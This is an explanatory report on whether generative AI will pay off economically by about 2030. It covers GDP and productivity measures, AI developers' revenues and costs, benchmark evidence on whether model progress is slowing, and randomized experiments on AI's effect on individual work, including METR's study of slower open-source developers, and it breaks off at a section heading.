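# Will AI pay off economically in the next few years, even if its progress seems to be slowing?

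## What the question asks and how economic payoff is measured

Economists, investors and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much the technology will add to economic output by about 2030. The debate is mostly about generative AI, especially large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use to write, analyse documents and produce computer code. Some think existing models can already do far more than people use them for, so output will grow even if new models seem less impressive. Others expect income from AI to lag behind the technology and investors to cut back as a result, which would slow the technology too. A large group in between expects real but small gains for years.

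Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year by the end of the decade to Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a modest boost. The world economy has historically grown by about 2 percent a year. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, half a point above the usual official and private forecasts. The economists expected this fairly ordinary growth even though they gave a 61 percent chance that by 2030 AI would reach at least the survey's "moderate" scenario,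 in which it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days.

### From a better model to the next model

That combination makes sense because technology raises output through several steps. Suppose a new model reads contracts more reliably than the last one, and a lawyer who uses it can review a contract in two hours instead of four. Her firm produces more only if she fills the spare two hours with work that clients want. National output rises noticeably only if many firms do the same and the people and money they free up are put to good use elsewhere. The AI company earns revenue only to the extent that it can charge the law firm for part of the gain, and that revenue helps pay for the next model. Some of the gain can be lost at every step, so a large improvement in the model can produce only a small economic gain.

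The steps also happen out of order. Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that firms spend resources on a transformative technology now and get the output later. Outside investors can cover the gap in the meantime. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. In November, it expected to receive about $84.6 billion from a stock market listing and a private share sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors base this kind of funding on expected revenue as much as actual revenue, and they can stop providing it before the revenue arrives.

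*Productivity and Employment*, Money and Banking's commentary on the Karger survey, reports that differing views of AI capabilities account for only a tiny fraction of the variance in forecasts of 2030 growth. Differing views of how those capabilities would affect the economy account for roughly 16 percent, about 50 times as much. Together, the two leave most of the variance unexplained.

### The measures

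Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians subtract imports, so if a US company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on imported chips, the project adds $40 million to US GDP. They also avoid counting the same output twice when one firm sells to another.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the third quarter of 2026, US businesses outside farming increased output by 3.7 percent and hours by 0.1 percent, so productivity rose 3.6 percent, according to official data in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). All three figures are annual rates.

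Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, splits growth in output per hour, or labour productivity, into three parts: better-qualified workers, more or better equipment for each worker (capital deepening), and total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If output per hour grows 3 percent, and equipment accounts for 1.5 points and skills for 0.5, TFP growth is 1 percent. The split matters for AI because building data centers can raise labour productivity just by adding capital, before anyone has learned to work more efficiently. Sytsma notes that TFP usually takes longer to respond.

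Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four economists at the US Federal Reserve (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes such a technology as one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. According to the paper, AI appears to do all three. Computers show how far such a technology can improve. The economist Charles Jones, cited by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), notes that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but that nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

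Compute means the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI models. Training a model on 20,000 specialised chips for 90 days, for example, uses 1.8 million chip-days of compute. Carollo and colleagues divide its uses into research (many small experiments), training (fitting the final model) and inference (running the model for customers). A company pays for research and training before it sells anything, while inference costs grow with every question a user asks. A popular AI product is therefore expensive to keep running, unlike most older software.

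Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips inside them. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years has $10 billion of capex immediately, but if it spreads the cost evenly, it subtracts only $2 billion a year from its profits. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. AI developers rent much of their compute from them, so a developer can owe very large sums that don't appear as its own capex. Observer reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in November 2026, with $70.7 billion of that due in the year to September 2027.

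The last measure, annualized revenue, is the one AI companies quote most and the easiest to misread. It scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic was taking in $5.4 billion a month in July 2026, or about $65 billion annualized, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX's IPO Crown*. To calculate its figure, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters column quoted in Willison (2026).

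A fast-growing company's annualized revenue is well above what it has earned so far. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports actual revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter.

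Comparing companies is harder still, because they can count the same kind of sale differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* compared how the two developers counted sales through cloud partners when each had annualized revenue of $25 billion or less. When Microsoft's cloud sold $100 of its models, OpenAI counted its $20 share as revenue. Anthropic counted the full $100 for a similar sale of its own models and booked Microsoft's share as a cost.

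Profit figures also need careful reading. Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was about $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation. Its operating result, which excludes such charges, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

### Useful, profitable, visible in GDP

"Paying off" can mean that AI is useful to its users, earns a profit for the companies that make it, or raises GDP. None of these guarantees another.

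A tenant pastes a letter in a foreign language into a free chatbot. The translation is worth $30 to her, she pays nothing, and the chatbot's maker spends a few cents on computing. She is better off, the maker is slightly worse off, and GDP does not move, because nobody has bought anything. (Had she been about to pay a translator $30, GDP would even fall at first.)

If a translation bureau subscribes to the same product for $1,000 a month, and serving the bureau costs the maker $400, the maker earns a profit. If the translators use the time saved to go home earlier and the bureau sells no more than before, the staff gain leisure but GDP doesn't change, because the bureau's extra $1,000 of costs offsets the maker's extra $1,000 of output in the national accounts. If the bureau instead uses the time to sell households another $5,000 of translations, GDP rises by about $5,000 and AI has paid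 off in every sense. If the maker's computing cost were $1,500, it would lose $500 a month, even though the product would be just as useful and have the same effect on GDP.

AI can also add to GDP or revenue without being useful. A household that pays $20 for an AI subscription and never uses it adds $20 to GDP and to the maker's revenue. Building a data center for the translation model raises GDP before the model has translated anything.

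OpenAI had 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2026, most of whom paid nothing, and it did not expect positive cash flow until after 2030, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026). Sytsma observes that GDP largely misses what free chatbots are worth to their users. Data centers, by contrast, already show up clearly in the statistics. Money and Banking estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth by early 2026, before subtracting imported equipment.

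### What counts as "short term" and "strong"

"Short term" means until roughly 2030, the nearer of the two horizons in the Karger survey (the other is 2050). Today's spending plans should have begun to produce results by then.

The natural yardstick for "strongly productive" is the computer and internet boom of about 1995 to 2005, the last time a digital technology clearly raised US productivity growth. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) puts growth in business output per hour at 3.22 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33 percent from 2004 to 2015. About 3 percent a year is a fair round number for the boom.

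The growth rate for the slow period is harder to determine because it depends on the dates chosen. The Tribune reports that official data show growth of 1.5 percent a year for the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. Gordon and Sayed (2024) find only 1.1 percent for 2010 to 2019, but they attribute much of the weakness to firms rehiring after the recession and calculate that growth would otherwise have been 1.9 percent. So 1.5 percent is a reasonable benchmark, though the rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

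This small difference adds up quickly. An hour of work that produces $100 of output today would produce about $106 after four years at 1.5 percent annual growth and about $113 at 3 percent. After ten years, the figures would be about $116 and $134.

U.S. productivity growth has already risen above the earlier slow rate, averaging 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. A strong payoff by 2030 would therefore mean growth of around 3 percent, sustained for several years, with good evidence that AI caused much of the increase. One good quarter would not be enough, because quarterly rates vary widely. Musalem gives a rate of 0.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026, while the third quarter's rate was 3.6 percent.

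This standard is demanding. The economists in the Karger survey forecast GDP growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, notes that the country last grew faster than that over a ten-year period in 1992–2001.

### Who expects what

Optimists expect AI to bring productivity growth back to boom rates or higher within a few years. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, has predicted "the most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes" (quoted from the Financial Times in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr is more guarded, but said in a speech that businesses may adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies (Federal Reserve, 2026).

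Others accept that AI is important and expect its effects to build up slowly. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, argues from history that "transformations take time" (2026).

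Pessimists about AI investment focus on costs. According to Asianet Newsable, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic kept about 44 percent of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. Rolfes said it would need to keep about 70 percent to meet its computing commitments. Anyone forecasting a collapse, which Rolfes did not, has to argue that gaps like this will not close in time.

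A fall in investment would not prove the optimists wrong about productivity. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* observed in 2025 that AI spending looked to many people like a bubble, but that bubbles can still leave real productivity gains behind. During the benchmark boom, internet shares collapsed from 2000 onwards, yet output per hour kept growing quickly for several more years.

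## Why AI progress can feel slower than tests show

Much of the doubt about AI's payoff comes from a belief that the models no longer improve as fast as they used to. That belief has spread three times since late 2024. Each time, users and commentators felt the new models were only a little better, while test scores kept rising.

### Three slowdown scares

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters the same month that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and for years developers had improved their models mainly by scaling up this stage.

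These reports concerned one method, and developers were already turning to another, reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers. This produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the following year's improvements came largely without bigger training runs. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10 percent to 25 percent between January and October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration.

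GPT-5 drew louder complaints when it came out in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in February that the step up from GPT-4 would resemble the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*. Users instead noticed shorter answers, a colder tone and tighter limits. Windows Central's *Did Sam Altman Oversell GPT-5?* quotes a user who felt that improvements had "slowed way down". The developer Kieran Klassen thought GPT-5 was very good, but more like a model from a year earlier. Its price was more striking, as Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist then at Princeton, found that one standard test cost $30 to run with GPT-5 and $400 with Anthropic's Opus 4.1, although Opus scored higher.

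The latest scare concerns GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Users had liked GPT-6 in September, but a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times (2026) described GPT-6.2's debut as "lackluster", and OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that some ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6, which one of them called the last great writing model.

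Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, the version for demanding professional work, did well in tests. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked only GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above Google's newest model. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost.

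### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of computer tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

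A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has about even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those odds are an average over very different tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

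GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. So GPT-5, which seemed like a disappointment, could handle tasks about 50% longer. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a horizon of eight hours was possible by then and did not see a very large jump. But he calculated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

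METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time has become shorter, whereas it would be getting longer if progress on this measure were slowing.

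However, the figures for long tasks are rough. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR could only put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but it mostly estimates how long people would need for them.

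A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that people often misread the original chart, which is somewhat understandable given the statistics. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that every AI test has a version of this problem. Tests can rank models, but there is no scale on which each extra point always means the same gain in ability. This makes it hard to tell from test scores whether progress is slowing or accelerating.

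The larger problem for the economy is that succeeding half the time is often not good enough, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 support this objection. Its 50 percent horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Most of METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

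In the November update, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, so developers find it harder to improve models at tasks like choosing a promising research question. METR's staff did see some progress in test design. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline acceptable, whereas a year earlier every model fell clearly short of acceptable. But METR has too few such tasks to predict how fast models will get better at them.

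Data from inside the AI companies suggest a bigger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work their staff gave to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figures. Projections from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, who work much more slowly than experts who know it.

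The gap matters for the pace of progress only if it is growing. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calls it a "messiness tax" and supposes that it may be a fixed proportion. In that case, ability at real work would double as fast as METR's horizon, but from a lower starting point. Naam, however, finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections did. A few months at one company are limited evidence, and staff may give harder work to a model they have learned to trust, which would lower the figure. Still, this is the best evidence that AI is improving more slowly at ordinary work than at tests.

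### The pace inside the companies

METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast the company's models were improving. It reported on 5 November 2026 that their scores on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It estimated that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

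Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both caveats and METR's view that the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3. Naam adds that some of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

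Customers could hardly have noticed this acceleration, because much of it happened in three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The jump came with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. According to company figures quoted in a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos was 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's index. The index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which the public could use, was only one point above it.

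In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, so progress had not slowed either. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

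### Why users notice less

Most people ask chatbots for things the models already do well. Last year's model could already write a good, polite email to a landlord, so someone who wants one may not notice that this year's model is better. People also adjust quickly. Bengio and colleagues observed that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates".

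When users notice a change, it may be in something that developers neglected. Altman admitted in January 2026 that OpenAI had "screwed that up" when it came to GPT-5.2's writing, because it had concentrated on reasoning and coding, according to Geo News' *Sam Altman admits performance decline in GPT-5.2* (2026). Someone who uses ChatGPT to write stories could reasonably think the model had got worse, even if programmers thought it had improved.

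Frequent releases make each step look small. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a company releases a model every six weeks, each model handles tasks only about 30 percent longer than the one before. Over a year, the same pace makes the tasks ten times as long, but users see that gain in small steps.

The gains also appear mostly on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task 0.9^10, or 35 percent, of the time. If its reliability per step rises to 95 percent, it completes the task 0.95^10, or 60 percent, of the time. Users who hand over the whole task see that larger gain, but users who ask only for single steps see mistakes fall from one in ten to one in 20, and might take weeks to notice.

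The same arithmetic explains how horizons can keep doubling while users see less and less. At 90 percent reliability, a model has even odds of completing about 6.6 steps in a row, and at 95 percent about 13.5. Going from 99 to 99.5 percent takes it from 69 steps to 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the task each time, but a person asking for single steps could hardly tell 99 percent from 99.5. (Real tasks are less regular, since a model can sometimes catch and repair its own mistakes.)

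Specialists who use AI for long tasks do notice the progress. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos and rival models, called them a "step-change in capability". It said that three weeks of analysis with them matched a year of manual testing for weaknesses, The Decoder reported. The company sells protection against AI-assisted attacks, so it has some interest in making the models sound formidable.

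Tests can also hide progress, because they become less useful over time. A model that scores 90 percent can gain at most ten more points, however much it improves. Researchers then write a harder test, but nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in software, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores, and many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them.

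In October, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder test that grades whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept an AI's change to it. This is a stricter standard than passing automatic checks. In the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has the best score, 49.1 percent. A casual reader might mistake this for a decline, because GPT-5 scored about 75 percent on the easier SWE-bench Verified a year earlier. The new test has too few results to show how fast models are improving yet, but it does show that maintainers would still reject about half of the best model's work.

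### What is slowing, and what it means for value

AI progress is not slowing on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up. Models are much less capable at open-ended work, and nobody has measured them on it for long enough to be sure how fast they are improving. Many users do perceive a slowdown, especially those who ask for short and simple things.

A model's economic value can change at a different pace from its capability and its reputation, because people gain from AI only when a task is worth handing over. Suppose the ten-step task takes a person four hours, while checking the AI's attempt takes two, and the person has to start from scratch if the attempt is wrong. With a success rate of 35 percent, using the AI takes 4.6 hours on average (two hours of checking, plus a 65 percent chance of four hours' work), which is longer than doing the task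 without it. At 60 percent, the average falls to 3.6 hours. The model saves no time on average until its success rate passes 50 percent, so years of steady improvement could add nothing to output before a small further gain made it useful.

AI can also become more valuable without becoming more capable. If checking took one hour instead of two, perhaps because the firm had built good automatic checks, even the 35 percent model would save some time. A new model that is no more capable than the last but costs a third as much to run could make it worthwhile to give AI work that was previously too expensive for it to do, even if reviewers were unimpressed by the model.

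## What experiments show about AI's effect on individual tasks

Researchers can directly measure whether AI saves people time or improves their work by randomly choosing who may use it, or for which tasks, and comparing the results. The choice is random because people who take up a new tool on their own are often keener or more skilled, and might have done better anyway. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) report that most estimates of the gain on individual tasks fall between 15 and 50 percent. But a few careful trials found no gain or even a loss.

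### Early results

The first experiments used models that now look primitive. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, summarises the main results. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT finished faster, and graders who did not know who had used it gave their work higher marks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. Novices improved by 30 percent or more, while the best agents hardly improved at all.

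Programmers seemed to gain even more. In a 2023 trial, developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, wrote a simple web server in 56 percent less time. Developers using AI in a trial at Google took 21 percent less time. Across three experiments at large companies, with nearly 5,000 developers in total, those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. But the share of test builds that worked fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error.

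### Which workers gain most

In most of the early studies, weaker or less experienced workers gained most from AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested whether less educated people also gain more. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and gave them all the same business problem, which was designed to require no specialist knowledge. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that explained what had gone wrong and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

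Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average better-educated participant did better than about 71 percent of the less educated ones. With AI, scores rose by 1.242 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.834 for the better educated, which shrank the gap to 0.139. Less educated people with AI therefore did considerably better than better-educated people without it.

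Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had not, and the less educated users did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. So the assistant's users had not simply copied answers they didn't understand. But the exercise took about 21 minutes, so it is little evidence of what happens to people's skills over months.

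Other experiments found that AI helped more skilled users more. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could study only with the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group did better on average on the final exam. Skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who would benefit, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who were poor at this gained little or did worse. Students rated their own skill with AI in a survey, so this measure is less reliable than an exam score. Giving novices a simple map of the topics made their results more even.

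An experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, which Imas also describes, found a similar divide. For five months, some owners could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice through WhatsApp, while the rest received a standard business guide. Average revenue and profit did not change significantly. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, but those that had been doing badly did 8 to 10 percent worse than similar businesses without one.

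The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. The participants in Argentina had a clear question and all the material in front of them, so the AI could supply the analysis and writing that some of them found hard. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice suited their business, and AI is less able to help someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

### Selling more in an online shop

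Most experiments measure how fast or how well people work, but a company cares more about whether customers buy more. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures this using seven randomized experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform kept prices the same and changed only whether a step in the shopping process used generative AI.

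| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | Sales up 2.1% |
| Personalised phone notifications | Standard human-written messages | No significant effect on sales |
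| Rewriting titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | No significant effect on sales |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Human workers, who handled few cases fully | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live customer-service chats | English-speaking agents without AI translation | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The chatbot's effect was large mostly because customers in the comparison group wrote in with a question and learned that nobody would answer it. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Customers who could use the chatbot and then turn to a person spent 11.5 percent more than those who had only human agents, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker. The advert titles show the opposite case. The platform had not adapted the model to advertising, and the model's titles tended to leave out words that shoppers search for.

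More customers bought something, but the average basket did not grow. Customers returned no more products than before and left ratings at least as good, so the AI does not seem to have led them to buy things they regretted.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive sales estimates together add about $5 in annual sales per consumer. That is worthwhile for a platform with hundreds of millions of customers, but it is not profit, and it excludes the cost of developing and running the AI. The managers also picked uses they thought were promising, so a random selection of the company's work would probably show smaller gains. One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others consulted for it during the project.

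### Experienced programmers who became slower

The most surprising result came from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons. It was designed to be more realistic than the early coding trials. The web server in the 2023 trial was a small exercise of a kind that models had probably seen many times in training. Other studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which can increase even when developers get no more useful work done.

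METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on established open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

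The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts had predicted larger savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and reading them. They also spent slightly more time doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some found that the work took less effort with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

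The slowdown was also larger on tasks that the developers knew well, where they could often have written the code straight away. They knew many things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as why an odd piece of code had to stay as it was, and the AI didn't have this information. But Becker and colleagues noted that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up these same developers.

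The size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent, depending on the averaging method. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data cannot show which tasks AI helped with. They are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

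### Does the slowdown still hold?

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, which can carry out a whole programming task on their own. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18 percent among the returning developers and by 4 percent among the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so a small slowdown is possible in both groups.

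METR calls these results only very weak evidence, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has two tasks. AI would cut the first from 20 hours to two, but the second takes two hours with or without it. If the developer submits only the second task, the experiment will show no time saved, even though AI would cut the total for both tasks from 22 hours to four.

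METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier for developers to refuse to take part. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI. Others started an agent on one task and worked on something else in the meantime, so it was unclear how many hours to count. METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the time saved and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before.

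The first trial also involved task selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones that were hard to describe. That could have made AI look worse in 2025 too, though it would not explain why the developers misjudged their speed on the tasks they did submit.

The slowdown is therefore a credible result about experts who used early-2025 tools on code they knew well, but a poor guide to programming now. Epoch AI's analysis of changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also suggests that AI's effect on programming has changed. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, and OpenAI's engineers are hardly typical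 users, so the finding shows what is possible rather than what is normal. The slowdown study's more lasting lesson is that people's feeling that AI saves them time is weak evidence that it does.

### From autocomplete to agents

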